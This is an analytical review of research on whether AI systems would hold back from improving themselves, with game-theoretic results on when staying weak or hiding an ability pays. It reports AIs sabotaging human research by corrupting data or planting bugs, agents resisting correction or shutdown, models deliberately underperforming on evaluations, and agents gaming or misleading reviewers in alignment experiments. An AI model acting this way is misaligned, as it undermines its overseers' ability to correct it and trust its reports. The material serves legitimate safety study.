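Alignment is the task of making a capable AI pursue its maker's goals. Salib accepts Bostrom's view that a capable machine could have almost any goal, and adds that nobody knows how to reliably give it the right one. Both points also apply when the maker is an AI, so an AI that builds a more capable AI runs the same risk as people do, that the new AI won't pursue its maker's goals.

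In Salib's example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and the maker is too weak to stop it. Giving the stronger AI an exact copy of its maker's goal may not help. If that goal is to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, each AI will try to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

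The first AI could instead train its successor on the same reward signal, or keep training itself. But a system can learn to value something that was only correlated with the reward. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting with fewer keys than chests. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless.

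In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure, because the first AI never valued paper clips for their own sake. With current methods, a system's learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, so the first AI can't write its goals directly into its successor.

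How much this should deter an AI depends on what it stands to gain. The decoding upgrade that might reverse an agent's goal was worth having only if the chance of a reversal was below one third. If an upgrade made the agent 100 times as successful, it would be worth having as long as the chance of a change of goals was below 99%, even if such a change left the agent with nothing. Salib's argument is therefore weakest in the case Bostrom singled out, where the agent's goals are unbounded and the possible gain is enormous.

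The choice also depends on what happens to an AI that holds back. Suppose the developers have a 50% chance of replacing the agent if it doesn't upgrade, and won't replace it if it does. Holding back is then worth 0.3 per guess instead of 0.6, and the agent should accept the decoding upgrade at any risk below about 83%.

### Gans's paper clip economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) had already reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. The model ranks agents by power, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paper clip AI starts with no power and can switch on a second AI that specialises either in research or in gaining power.

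The research AI can't take anything from its maker, so the paper clip AI is willing to switch it on. The other AI would soon be stronger than its maker and would use all the resources it could find to grow even stronger, leaving nothing for paper clips. A paper clip AI that foresees this will never switch on the other AI. Gans concludes that such a paper clip AI could get resources from people only by trading with them.

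Salib points out that the model rests on two strong assumptions, that an AI can improve itself only by building separate specialists and that it can't align them. Gans considers whether the paper clip AI could order its specialist to hand over whatever power it gained, but argues that the specialist could never be certain it had gained enough and so would go on using resources to get more. He also concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while staying committed to its original goal, and he leaves open whether that is possible.

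Salib's argument doesn't need the first assumption, because an AI that retrains itself could lose its goals just as one that builds a successor could. It also implies more restraint than Gans's argument, in which the AI does as much research as it likes and refuses only to create a rival for power.

### Which ability comes first

For Salib, whether an AI holds back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. They could emerge in six orders:

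| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Salib's danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | Low |
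| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

An AI would hold back from improving itself only in the two orders that end with alignment. Salib also rates "recognise, align, improve" as safe because the AI must solve two hard problems before it can begin improving itself. But the same is true of "align, recognise, improve", which he rates as highly dangerous. In both orders, the AI can align a successor by the time it can build one, so it has no reason to wait.

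Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because AI systems will probably acquire easier abilities first. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be able to do advanced machine learning research. Aligning the result is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. People fit the same pattern. Most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can improve on the best existing systems, and none has solved alignment.

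Salib thinks that if he is wrong about the order, and alignment is easier than improving AI, that would probably be good news, because people can already improve AI and so should solve alignment soon. But this wouldn't make AI systems hold back. An AI that can pass its own goals on to a successor has no reason to wait, whether or not those goals suit people.

### Holding back together

Even if every AI would rather not improve itself, each might do so for fear that the others will. Salib compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player as long as everyone else cooperates.

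Suppose an AI that holds back gets 3 if all the others hold back and 0 otherwise, while an AI that improves itself gets 2 if all the others hold back and 1 otherwise. If Q is the probability that all the others hold back, an AI gets 3Q on average by holding back and 1 + Q by improving itself, so it should hold back if Q is above one half. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of holding back, Q is 53% with six others and 48% with seven. Cooperation is therefore much easier when there are few AIs, and Salib expects that very few will be able to improve themselves at first.

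Salib also thinks AIs could cooperate in ways that people can't. They might show one another their code, or predict one another because they are copies. They might work together to stop people from building better AI, by corrupting data or planting bugs in research code. But showing code helps only if the others can understand it, which Salib acknowledges may be hard. An AI that can't work out its successor's goals from billions of numbers will also struggle to work out a rival's intentions that way. AIs from competing developers would face this difficulty, though copies of the same AI could avoid it.

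### What an ideal self-modifier would do

Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At every step, their agent picks both an ordinary action and the policy that will choose its next action, so it can rewrite itself completely at any time.

One of their examples is a chess-playing AI that gets a reward between 0 and 1 for its play. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

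| Type of agent | Which utility function it uses | Whether it foresees that the change will affect its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after the change | Makes no difference | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Is indifferent, and may use the bug by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Leaves the bug alone, because its later self would stop trying to win |

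Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a realistic agent. If a new policy would make a worse choice than the current one after some possible observation, the agent won't adopt it, because it assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability and so the new policy has a lower expected utility. The same reasoning applies to each later change, so every policy the agent ever uses is as good as its first, judged by its original utility function.

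Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a definite gain. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes to themselves.

The theorem applies the argument from extra options to the agent's own design, since a realistic agent can always decline to change itself. It doesn't contradict Salib, because a realistic agent would accept a change that made it compute faster and act the same, and would reject one that it expected to spoil its goals. But the model assumes that the agent knows what every possible policy would do, whereas Salib's AI doesn't know what its successor would do. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

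### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is almost perfect. At the start, it may choose a plan worth up to ε less than the best available. It receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and values utility at each step γ times as much as at the step before. If γ is 0.9, the maximum total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

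A loss of size L that begins at step t is worth only γ^(t−1) × L from the agent's standpoint at the start. The agent may overlook the loss as long as this is no more than ε. By step t, its expected loss from then on can therefore be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is there because the agent can't lose more than everything. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows like this:

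| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 and later | 10 (everything) |

For example, suppose an agent gets 1 for every step at which it presses a button. At the start, it turns itself into an agent that will press the button for 66 steps and then never again. Valued from the start, this loses just under 0.01, which is within the permitted error, but valued from step 67, it loses all 10. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and whose choices always stayed within 0.01 of the best, would keep pressing. The limit of 0.01 doesn't apply to the self-modifying agent's later choices, because it has handed them to a different agent.

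Errors of belief don't build up like this. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its probabilities for what it will observe next may be wrong by up to 0.01. Its largest possible loss is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 1.65 at every step. That is far more than 0.01 at the beginning, but from step 50 onwards it is less than the errors of choice could cause. The limit stays constant because the agent never adopts a policy that looks worse by its own beliefs, and those beliefs stay about as accurate as before.

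Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases and don't predict that real agents would do this badly. Their result also gives the agent itself little reason to hold back, since by its own discounted standard it never loses more than 0.01. The people who built it might have more reason to worry, especially if they cared equally about every step and added the discount only to make planning manageable. It is also unclear whether an agent that knew about its errors would be more cautious, since it could reason about them incorrectly too.

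### Improvements that leave goals alone

An AI could become more capable without retraining, by running on faster hardware or running more copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but argues that getting it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop new priorities. However, an AI might rent more chips instead, and it could increase its speed gradually and watch for changes in its priorities.

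Salib argues that copies of an AI would be rivals if their goals were self-centred, and that large groups often do things none of their members want. An AI could reduce both risks by giving each copy a short task and deleting the copy afterwards. These methods may not produce a superintelligence, but they could take an AI well beyond the level where Salib expects it to stop.

An AI could also make small changes to itself and undo any that go wrong. Salib objected, in a reply to readers on the AI Alignment Forum, that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones and so would refuse to change back. The AI could instead leave itself unmodified and test an altered copy before giving it any power, but a copy with different goals might still behave well during the tests.

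Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. An AI that wants only paper clips can check its successor by counting the paper clips it makes, but an AI that wants people to flourish has no check that simple. The AIs that people have most reason to fear might then be the least hesitant to improve themselves. Salib answers that an AI may learn a messy goal even if its designers wrote down a simple one. He notes that this is true of current machine learning but needn't be true of every possible AI.

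Finally, Salib's argument is about AIs that plan rationally to achieve definite goals. An AI with vague or shifting goals has little to protect, so it might improve itself without hesitation. Salib also sets aside tools without definite goals that people might use to improve AI, although he considers them a serious danger.

### AI systems at work on their successors

Salib predicted that AI progress would plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". In 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research that goes into new AI systems, and progress hasn't levelled off. But laboratories still decide what to build, so this doesn't refute Salib's account of what AIs would choose. It does mean that any reluctance AIs have hasn't slowed the people who use them.

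His claim that alignment will come last is easier to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in much smaller models. They reduced all ten. Their best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

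In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap between that version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72% of the same gap. Anthropic presents this as a step towards having Claude align its own successors.

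*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier project in which AI agents worked on a problem much like the one Salib's AI would face: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The goal was to match a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that on one dataset, nine agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

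These results suggest that the ability to align a successor may not lag far behind the ability to build one, which would leave an AI little reason to pause. But Sonnet 5 only had to improve a model's behaviour on tests that people had chosen, while the AI Salib describes would have to make sure that its successor shared its goals, including any that no test measured. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on a general index of ability compared with Sonnet 5's 156. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

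They also looked for cheating, and found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents submitted. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others had imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. All of this was aimed at higher scores, and Chen and colleagues report no attempt to stall the research, the kind of sabotage that might come from an AI that feared its successors. But the agents were doing alignment research, the one kind that such an AI should be glad to do, so the absence of sabotage is only weak evidence that they have no such fear.

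### How models respond to changes in themselves

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, could test new versions, and decided when to stop. Stroganov ran each model three times with no goal, three times with the goal of making itself happier, and three times with the goal of making itself better.

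Two Claude models chose to stop in all of their runs. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds, on the grounds that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and in another it was still adding to its prompt after 100 rounds. Grok-4 tended to stop unless its task was to improve itself. The values the models wrote into their prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, stayed largely the same.

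These differences are evidence against any simple claim that capable AIs will improve themselves or that they will hold back. However, a new prompt changes a model much less than retraining does. Opus 4.5 also said it stopped because it saw no need to continue, while Salib's AI would stop because it was afraid of what it might become.

That fear depends on what an AI regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five models to describe themselves in different ways. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's numerical parameters, the running program, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. None of the training examples expressed a wish to protect any of these things. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve a plan to permanently end one of them.

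Each version became more likely to refuse when the plan would end the thing it identified with. The refusal rate rose by 45 percentage points for parameters, 52 for the running program, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Models trained to identify with their family also became much more willing to accept changes to everything else, including their goals. Such a model might accept a successor with different goals as long as the successor belonged to the same family.

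The training also affected how the models regarded copies of themselves, which Salib expects to be rivals. Before training, the models almost never said that an identical copy was themselves, and they agreed to let one replace them 47% of the time. Models trained to identify with their goal called the copy themselves 80% of the time and agreed to the replacement 95% of the time. They agreed to let an unrelated model replace them only 52% of the time.

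Hao and Ho also report that when models that could identify with more than one copy were given control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a model might act differently if it really had that control. But the results suggest that whether an AI sees its successor as a threat could depend on how its developers trained it to describe itself.

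## Whether an agent can hide, ignore or hand off its advantage

Osborne's Player 2 does worse when it knows the state, and a driver in Chicken can gain by being unable to swerve. Someone who thinks that almost any agent would want to improve itself can accept both results and still deny that they are reasons to stay weak, because a stronger agent can do whatever a weaker one would do. If weakness brings an advantage, the agent could become stronger and then hide its strength, commit to acting as before, or let something simpler make the decision.

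### Neyman's objection

The most precise version of this reply is an objection to how game theorists measure the value of information. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual examples make the wrong comparison. They compare a game in which a player is ignorant with a separate game in which the player is informed and everyone knows it, so both the player's knowledge and the others' beliefs differ. Neyman instead placed both situations inside one larger game and proved that, in that game, a player whose own information improves can't be worse off in equilibrium.

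Osborne's game shows how this works. Suppose again that Player 1 knows only how likely Player 2 is to be informed. With the payoffs used earlier, where ε is 0.1, there are two cases:

| Chance that Player 2 knows the state | Player 1 chooses | Payoff if Player 2 knows | Payoff if Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | B | 3 | 2 |
| Above one half | T | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In both rows, Player 2 does better by knowing the state. This holds for other values of ε too, since the second-row payoffs are 3ε with knowledge and 2ε without. Player 1 can't tell whether Player 2 is informed, so Player 1 must act the same either way, and an informed Player 2 can still choose L, as an ignorant one would. In Osborne's example, Player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3 because Player 1's belief changes, which moves Player 2 from the first row to the second.

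The same reasoning applies to ability, as one might expect from Gossner's result that extra ability can be treated as extra knowledge. In Chicken, a driver whose steering works can act as if it has locked, as long as the other driver can't tell the difference.

Neyman's result suggests that an agent may have a reason to appear weak, but not to actually be weak. It doesn't settle what an agent should do if others can predict its choice. Suppose someone offers Player 2 a secret look at the state. Player 2 does better by looking, whatever Player 1 does. Player 1 can work this out, concludes that Player 2 has looked, and chooses T. Player 2 then gets 0.3 instead of the 2 it would have got without the offer. Turning the offer down where Player 1 can see would be worth up to 1.7 to Player 2.

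Neyman's comparison is right for an agent whose choice can't affect what others believe. An agent that can visibly give up an advantage should instead compare the two separate games, because it is in effect choosing which one to play.

An agent that has only a range of probabilities can be worse off with more information even when it hides that information from others. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives a game in which this happens to a player who judges each option by its worst case. The cause is dilation, in which new information widens the agent's range of probabilities. Dilation also led Bradley and Steele's cautious agent to refuse a good bet.

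### Games in which information is safe

In some games, an agent has no need to hide what it knows. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who alone learns something can't lose by it, even if the opponent knows. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give an example with two states, which here are equally likely. Player 2 pays Player 1 these amounts:

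| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If neither player knows the state, Player 1's expected payoff is one third. If only Player 1 knows it, choosing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2 gives an average of one half, whatever Player 2 does. But if both know it, Player 2 always chooses Right in state 1, and Player 1 gets nothing there. State 2 is still worth one half to Player 1, so the average falls to one quarter. Player 1 therefore gains from learning the state privately, but does worse when both players learn it than when neither does, because Player 2 can use the information too. An improvement that a rival can copy may also leave an agent worse off.

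Information is also safe if the players' interests coincide closely enough. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001) studied games in which, once the players have the extra information, one outcome gives all of them their highest possible payoff. They proved that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. For example, suppose a hiker is equally likely to be lost in either of two valleys, and two rescuers each get 1 if they both search the right valley and 0 otherwise. Each rescuer can expect 0.5 if neither knows where the hiker is, and 1 if both know.

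The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium. If each rescuer expects the other to search the first valley regardless, both will go there and still average 0.5. Its condition is also hard to meet. Bassan and colleagues proved that if a set of possible payoffs has no single combination that is best for everyone, there is some game with those payoffs in which a player would prefer less information. Osborne's game has no such combination, because Player 1 gets nothing when Player 2 gets its highest payoff, 3.

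More information can still make agents worse off when they play in teams. *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) describes two teams that each try to match a number between 0 and 1 with the average of their members' choices. A team's penalty grows with its distance from the number, and increases by 2 if the other team matches the number exactly. If nobody knows the number, both teams choose 0.5 and each has an expected penalty of one sixth. If everyone knows it, each team does best by matching it exactly, so each receives a penalty of 2.

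That game isn't zero-sum. In zero-sum contests between teams, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved that more information can't hurt a team if its members can coordinate their random choices and some technical conditions hold. They warn that a player's freedom to ignore information isn't enough to prove this; the proof also needs the match between equilibrium payoffs and guarantees described earlier.

### Hiding an advantage

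Outside these safe classes, an agent that wants to be strong and still be treated as weak could try to hide its strength. But others may guess what it has done, as Player 1 does when Player 2 gets a secret offer, and using an advantage tends to reveal it.

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this second difficulty with a game in which one of two players wins 10 points each round. One of two equally likely payoff tables applies throughout, and only Player 1 knows which. Player 1 wins the points only if the players choose Top and Left under the first table, or Bottom and Right under the second. Otherwise, Player 2 wins them.

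In a single round, Player 1 should choose Top in the first table and Bottom in the second, which gives an average of 5. A Player 1 who didn't know the table would average 2.5. But after seeing this move, Player 2 knows which table applies and can hold Player 1 to nothing from then on. These are Player 1's averages over five rounds:

| What Player 1 does | Average per round |
|---|---|
| Uses the information from the start | 1 |
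| Never uses it | 2.5 |
| Ignores it for four rounds, then uses it in the last | 3 |

Player 1 keeps the advantage by hiding it, but then can't use it for most of the game. Hiding an ability is therefore most worthwhile if using it once near the end is enough, and least worthwhile if the agent needs it every day.

The people in Jacquemet and Koessler's experiment couldn't completely ignore what they knew, even when ignoring it was the best strategy. Still, the information never lowered their average payoff below what uninformed players got. But this game is zero-sum, and imperfect concealment may be more harmful in a game like Osborne's.

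### Committing not to use it

An agent can acquire an advantage openly if it first binds itself not to use it in ways that would make others react badly.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) includes an example from economics where this would help. Two firms make the same product, which costs 3 per unit to make and sells for 15 minus the total number of units they produce. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns a profit of 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader makes 6 units, knowing that the follower's best response is to make only 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than it would have earned without seeing the leader's output.

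The follower could avoid this loss by committing to make 4 units whatever it sees. The leader would then do best by making 4 as well, and each would earn 16. But the commitment has to be binding. If the leader made 6 units anyway, the follower would earn 8 by keeping to its plan and 9 by cutting back to 3, so a follower free to change its mind would cut back. The commitment also doesn't help if the leader has already produced its 6 units or never hears of it.

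Greater ability can make a commitment harder to believe. Schelling's house buyer bet $5,000 that they wouldn't pay more than $16,000, which helped only if the seller believed the buyer couldn't escape the bet. A cleverer buyer might find a way out, and a seller who suspected this would hold out for a higher price. An outside mechanism can help because it doesn't depend on the agent's restraint. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions cryptographic systems that enforce commitments without a central authority, but notes that they have their own security risks.

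### Letting something simpler decide

An agent can also hand the decision to someone who lacks its advantage. In Osborne's game, Player 2 could learn the state and leave the choice to an assistant who doesn't know it. The assistant would choose L, Player 1 would choose B, and Player 2 would get 2 while keeping the knowledge for other purposes. This would work only if Player 1 were sure that Player 2 couldn't contact the assistant.

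Fershtman and Judd (1987) found in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that owners of competing firms who want profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it if the managers know one another's incentives. Suppose the two firms in the example choose output at the same time, and one owner tells a manager to maximise sales revenue and ignore costs. The manager makes 6 units, and the rival cuts back to 3. The first firm now earns 18, the same profit it would earn as the leader.

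The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner has only these two instructions to choose from, the profits are as follows, with the first firm's given first:

| | Second manager maximises profit | Second manager maximises sales |
|---|---|---|
| First manager maximises profit | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| First manager maximises sales | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each owner earns more by choosing sales, whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 10 instead of 16. Delegation makes the market a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps an owner only if the rival doesn't delegate too. The result also depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms selling different products compete on price, owners make their managers less eager to sell.

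Delegation also fails if it is secret or easy to reverse. If the rival doesn't know about the manager's instructions, it keeps making 4 units. The manager then makes 5.5, and the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without delegating. If the rival does know and cuts back to 3 units, the owner has a reason to privately tell the manager to maximise profit instead. The manager would then make 4.5 units and raise the firm's profit from 18 to 20.25. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back that much.

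### Publishing a program

A computer program can avoid some of these problems because others can read its instructions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each submit a program to play for them, where each program can read the other's instructions.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Aaronson's payoffs, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both then get 3, and neither has a reason to switch, because a player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. They cooperate even though they play only once and their abilities are unlimited. In Osborne's game, an informed Player 2 could publish a program that follows the updateless policy described earlier, so that Player 1 could verify the policy.

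One weakness of requiring an exact copy is that two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but the chain eventually ends when one of them cooperates outright. If the probability of cooperating outright is 0.1, the chain has an average of 10 steps. An opponent that always defects then gets 4 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.3, so it would do better to cooperate.

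Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this approach becomes harder with more players. If there are three players and each program simulates the other two, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Published programs also don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too, because neither player gains by replacing only its own. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome the players can reach by choosing their moves independently can be an equilibrium if it gives each of them at least what they could guarantee themselves, according to Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes one player always cooperating while the other cooperates half the time,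 which gives the first player 1.5 and the second 3.5. Gilboa and Samet's limited player could get the same division through blackmail, so the players still have to settle who gets the better deal.

Finally, most of this theory leaves out the effort of reading or running another player's program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which a player can simulate the other, but doing so lowers its own payoff. In these games, simulation can produce cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the players worse off by making new threats possible.

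### What others can see of an AI system

Whether an AI system could hide, ignore or hand off its advantage depends on what others can find out about it. Its developer can run copies of it in many invented situations and has records of its training. A rival may have only the system's answers and whatever test results the developer publishes. The system can therefore hide an ability from a rival more easily than from its developer.

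Published evaluations show a good deal of what a system can do, but they are less reliable for showing what it can't do. A test may miss abilities that different instructions or more tools would bring out, and a system with a reason to look weak might do badly on purpose. People who know this may not believe a low score, just as Player 1 may not believe that Player 2 is ignorant.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model. A rival can then test it as often as it likes, or check whether two files are identical, as Tennenholtz's program does. But a rival can't read the weights to learn what the model will do, as it could with a short program. Salib's AIs would face the same difficulty if they showed one another their code. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, which aren't in the weights, and someone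 dealing with a model over a network may not know which weights it is using. In experiments that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites, language models both cooperated and deceived when they played games with readable programs.

Transparency makes it harder for an agent to hide its advantage, but easier for others to believe that it has committed to ignoring the advantage or has delegated the decision. An agent therefore has the most reason to stay weak if others can see its abilities but can't verify its promises. Player 2 is in this position in Osborne's game when everyone knows that it has learned the state. Many current AI systems are in a similar position, because test scores make their abilities public but their future behaviour is hard to verify.

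An overseer can partly solve this problem by restricting the system from outside. If a developer removes a system's access to a bank account, others don't have to trust its promise not to spend the money, and the system keeps its other abilities. But the more capable the system is, the harder it may be for others to believe it can't get around the restriction.

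## Whether the loss falls on the smarter agent or on its group

An agent whose strength others can see may do better by staying weak, but only if the harm from its strength falls on the agent itself. Some results that people cite against greater intelligence instead show that a group does worse when all its members become smarter. Each member might still gain by becoming smarter, whatever the others do.

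### An upgrading dilemma

Suppose two agents can each stay as they are or upgrade, with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 upgrades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Upgrading gives an agent 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't upgrade, and 2 instead of 1 if the other does. Both therefore upgrade and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both agents would sign an enforceable agreement not to upgrade.

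In Seeman's second game, by contrast, a faster machine lowers its owner's payoff from 3 to 0, so the owner would refuse it even without an agreement to do so. To tell the two cases apart, an experiment has to change one agent's ability rather than everyone's at once, let the others respond, and measure that agent's payoff.

When one agent upgrades, the others may respond by upgrading too. Suppose Agent 2 stays as it is unless it sees Agent 1 upgrade, and then copies the upgrade with probability r. Agent 1 gets 4(1 − r) + 2r, or 4 − 2r, on average by upgrading and 3 by holding back, so it should hold back if r is above one half. Even a selfish agent may therefore pass up an improvement that rivals would quickly copy. But this requires Agent 2 to wait, and it has no reason to wait unless it expects Agent 1 to copy its upgrade too. The AIs in Salib's stag hunt have an easier problem, since each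 prefers to hold back if the others will.

### Groups of reasoning models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether language models cooperate less when they reason before answering. In its public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep or contribute all of them. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among the four players. A player who contributes gets only 50 of those points back, but each of the other three also gets 50.

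GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games. When the researchers made it reason through 15 steps first, it contributed 33% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20 of 100 games. The gap was even wider between two Google models, which contributed in 100 games and 2 games. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions fell only from 99 games to 93 when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 games without reasoning.

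Li and Shirado then tested groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, running 100 games of 10 rounds for each mix. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (These figures seem to count only what the group gained beyond what it would have had by keeping every point, a gain of at most 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but GPT-4o also contributed less as the game went on. In groups with two of each, the share of players contributing fell from about 58% to below 50%.

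Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning eventually lowers earnings even for individuals, but they base this on comparing groups with more o1 players to groups with fewer. Testing whether one player gains by switching from GPT-4o to o1 would require comparing a single o1 among three GPT-4o players with a member of an all-GPT-4o group, who gains about 98 points per round. A player that never contributes gains 50 points from each contribution by someone else, so it gains more than 98 if the other three contribute more than about two thirds of the time. Whether switching helps in a long game therefore depends on how far the partners' cooperation falls. In a single round, keeping the points always earns 50 more than contributing them.

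In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let players punish each other. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between two institutions, only one of which allowed rewards and punishments. It could then contribute up to 20 tokens, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared among that institution's members. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Each agent would get 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

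| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

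The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but free riding doesn't explain all of their low payoffs. As o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more and earned less. At the high reasoning setting, its contributions alone would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens, so punishments must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round. Since all the agents in a game ran the same model, these results don't show whether one agent would have gained by reasoning less.

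### Crowding a shared resource

Smarter agents may also harm a group by thinking alike. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language models decided in each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. A model won a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there wasn't. Otherwise, it lost a point.

With four agents and two units, agents that tossed coins would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find the same patterns in past demand and so act alike. If they are right, an agent that could predict the others without being as predictable itself would profit by doing the opposite. Each agent would then have a reason to be smarter than the rest, even though the group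 suffers when all reason alike.

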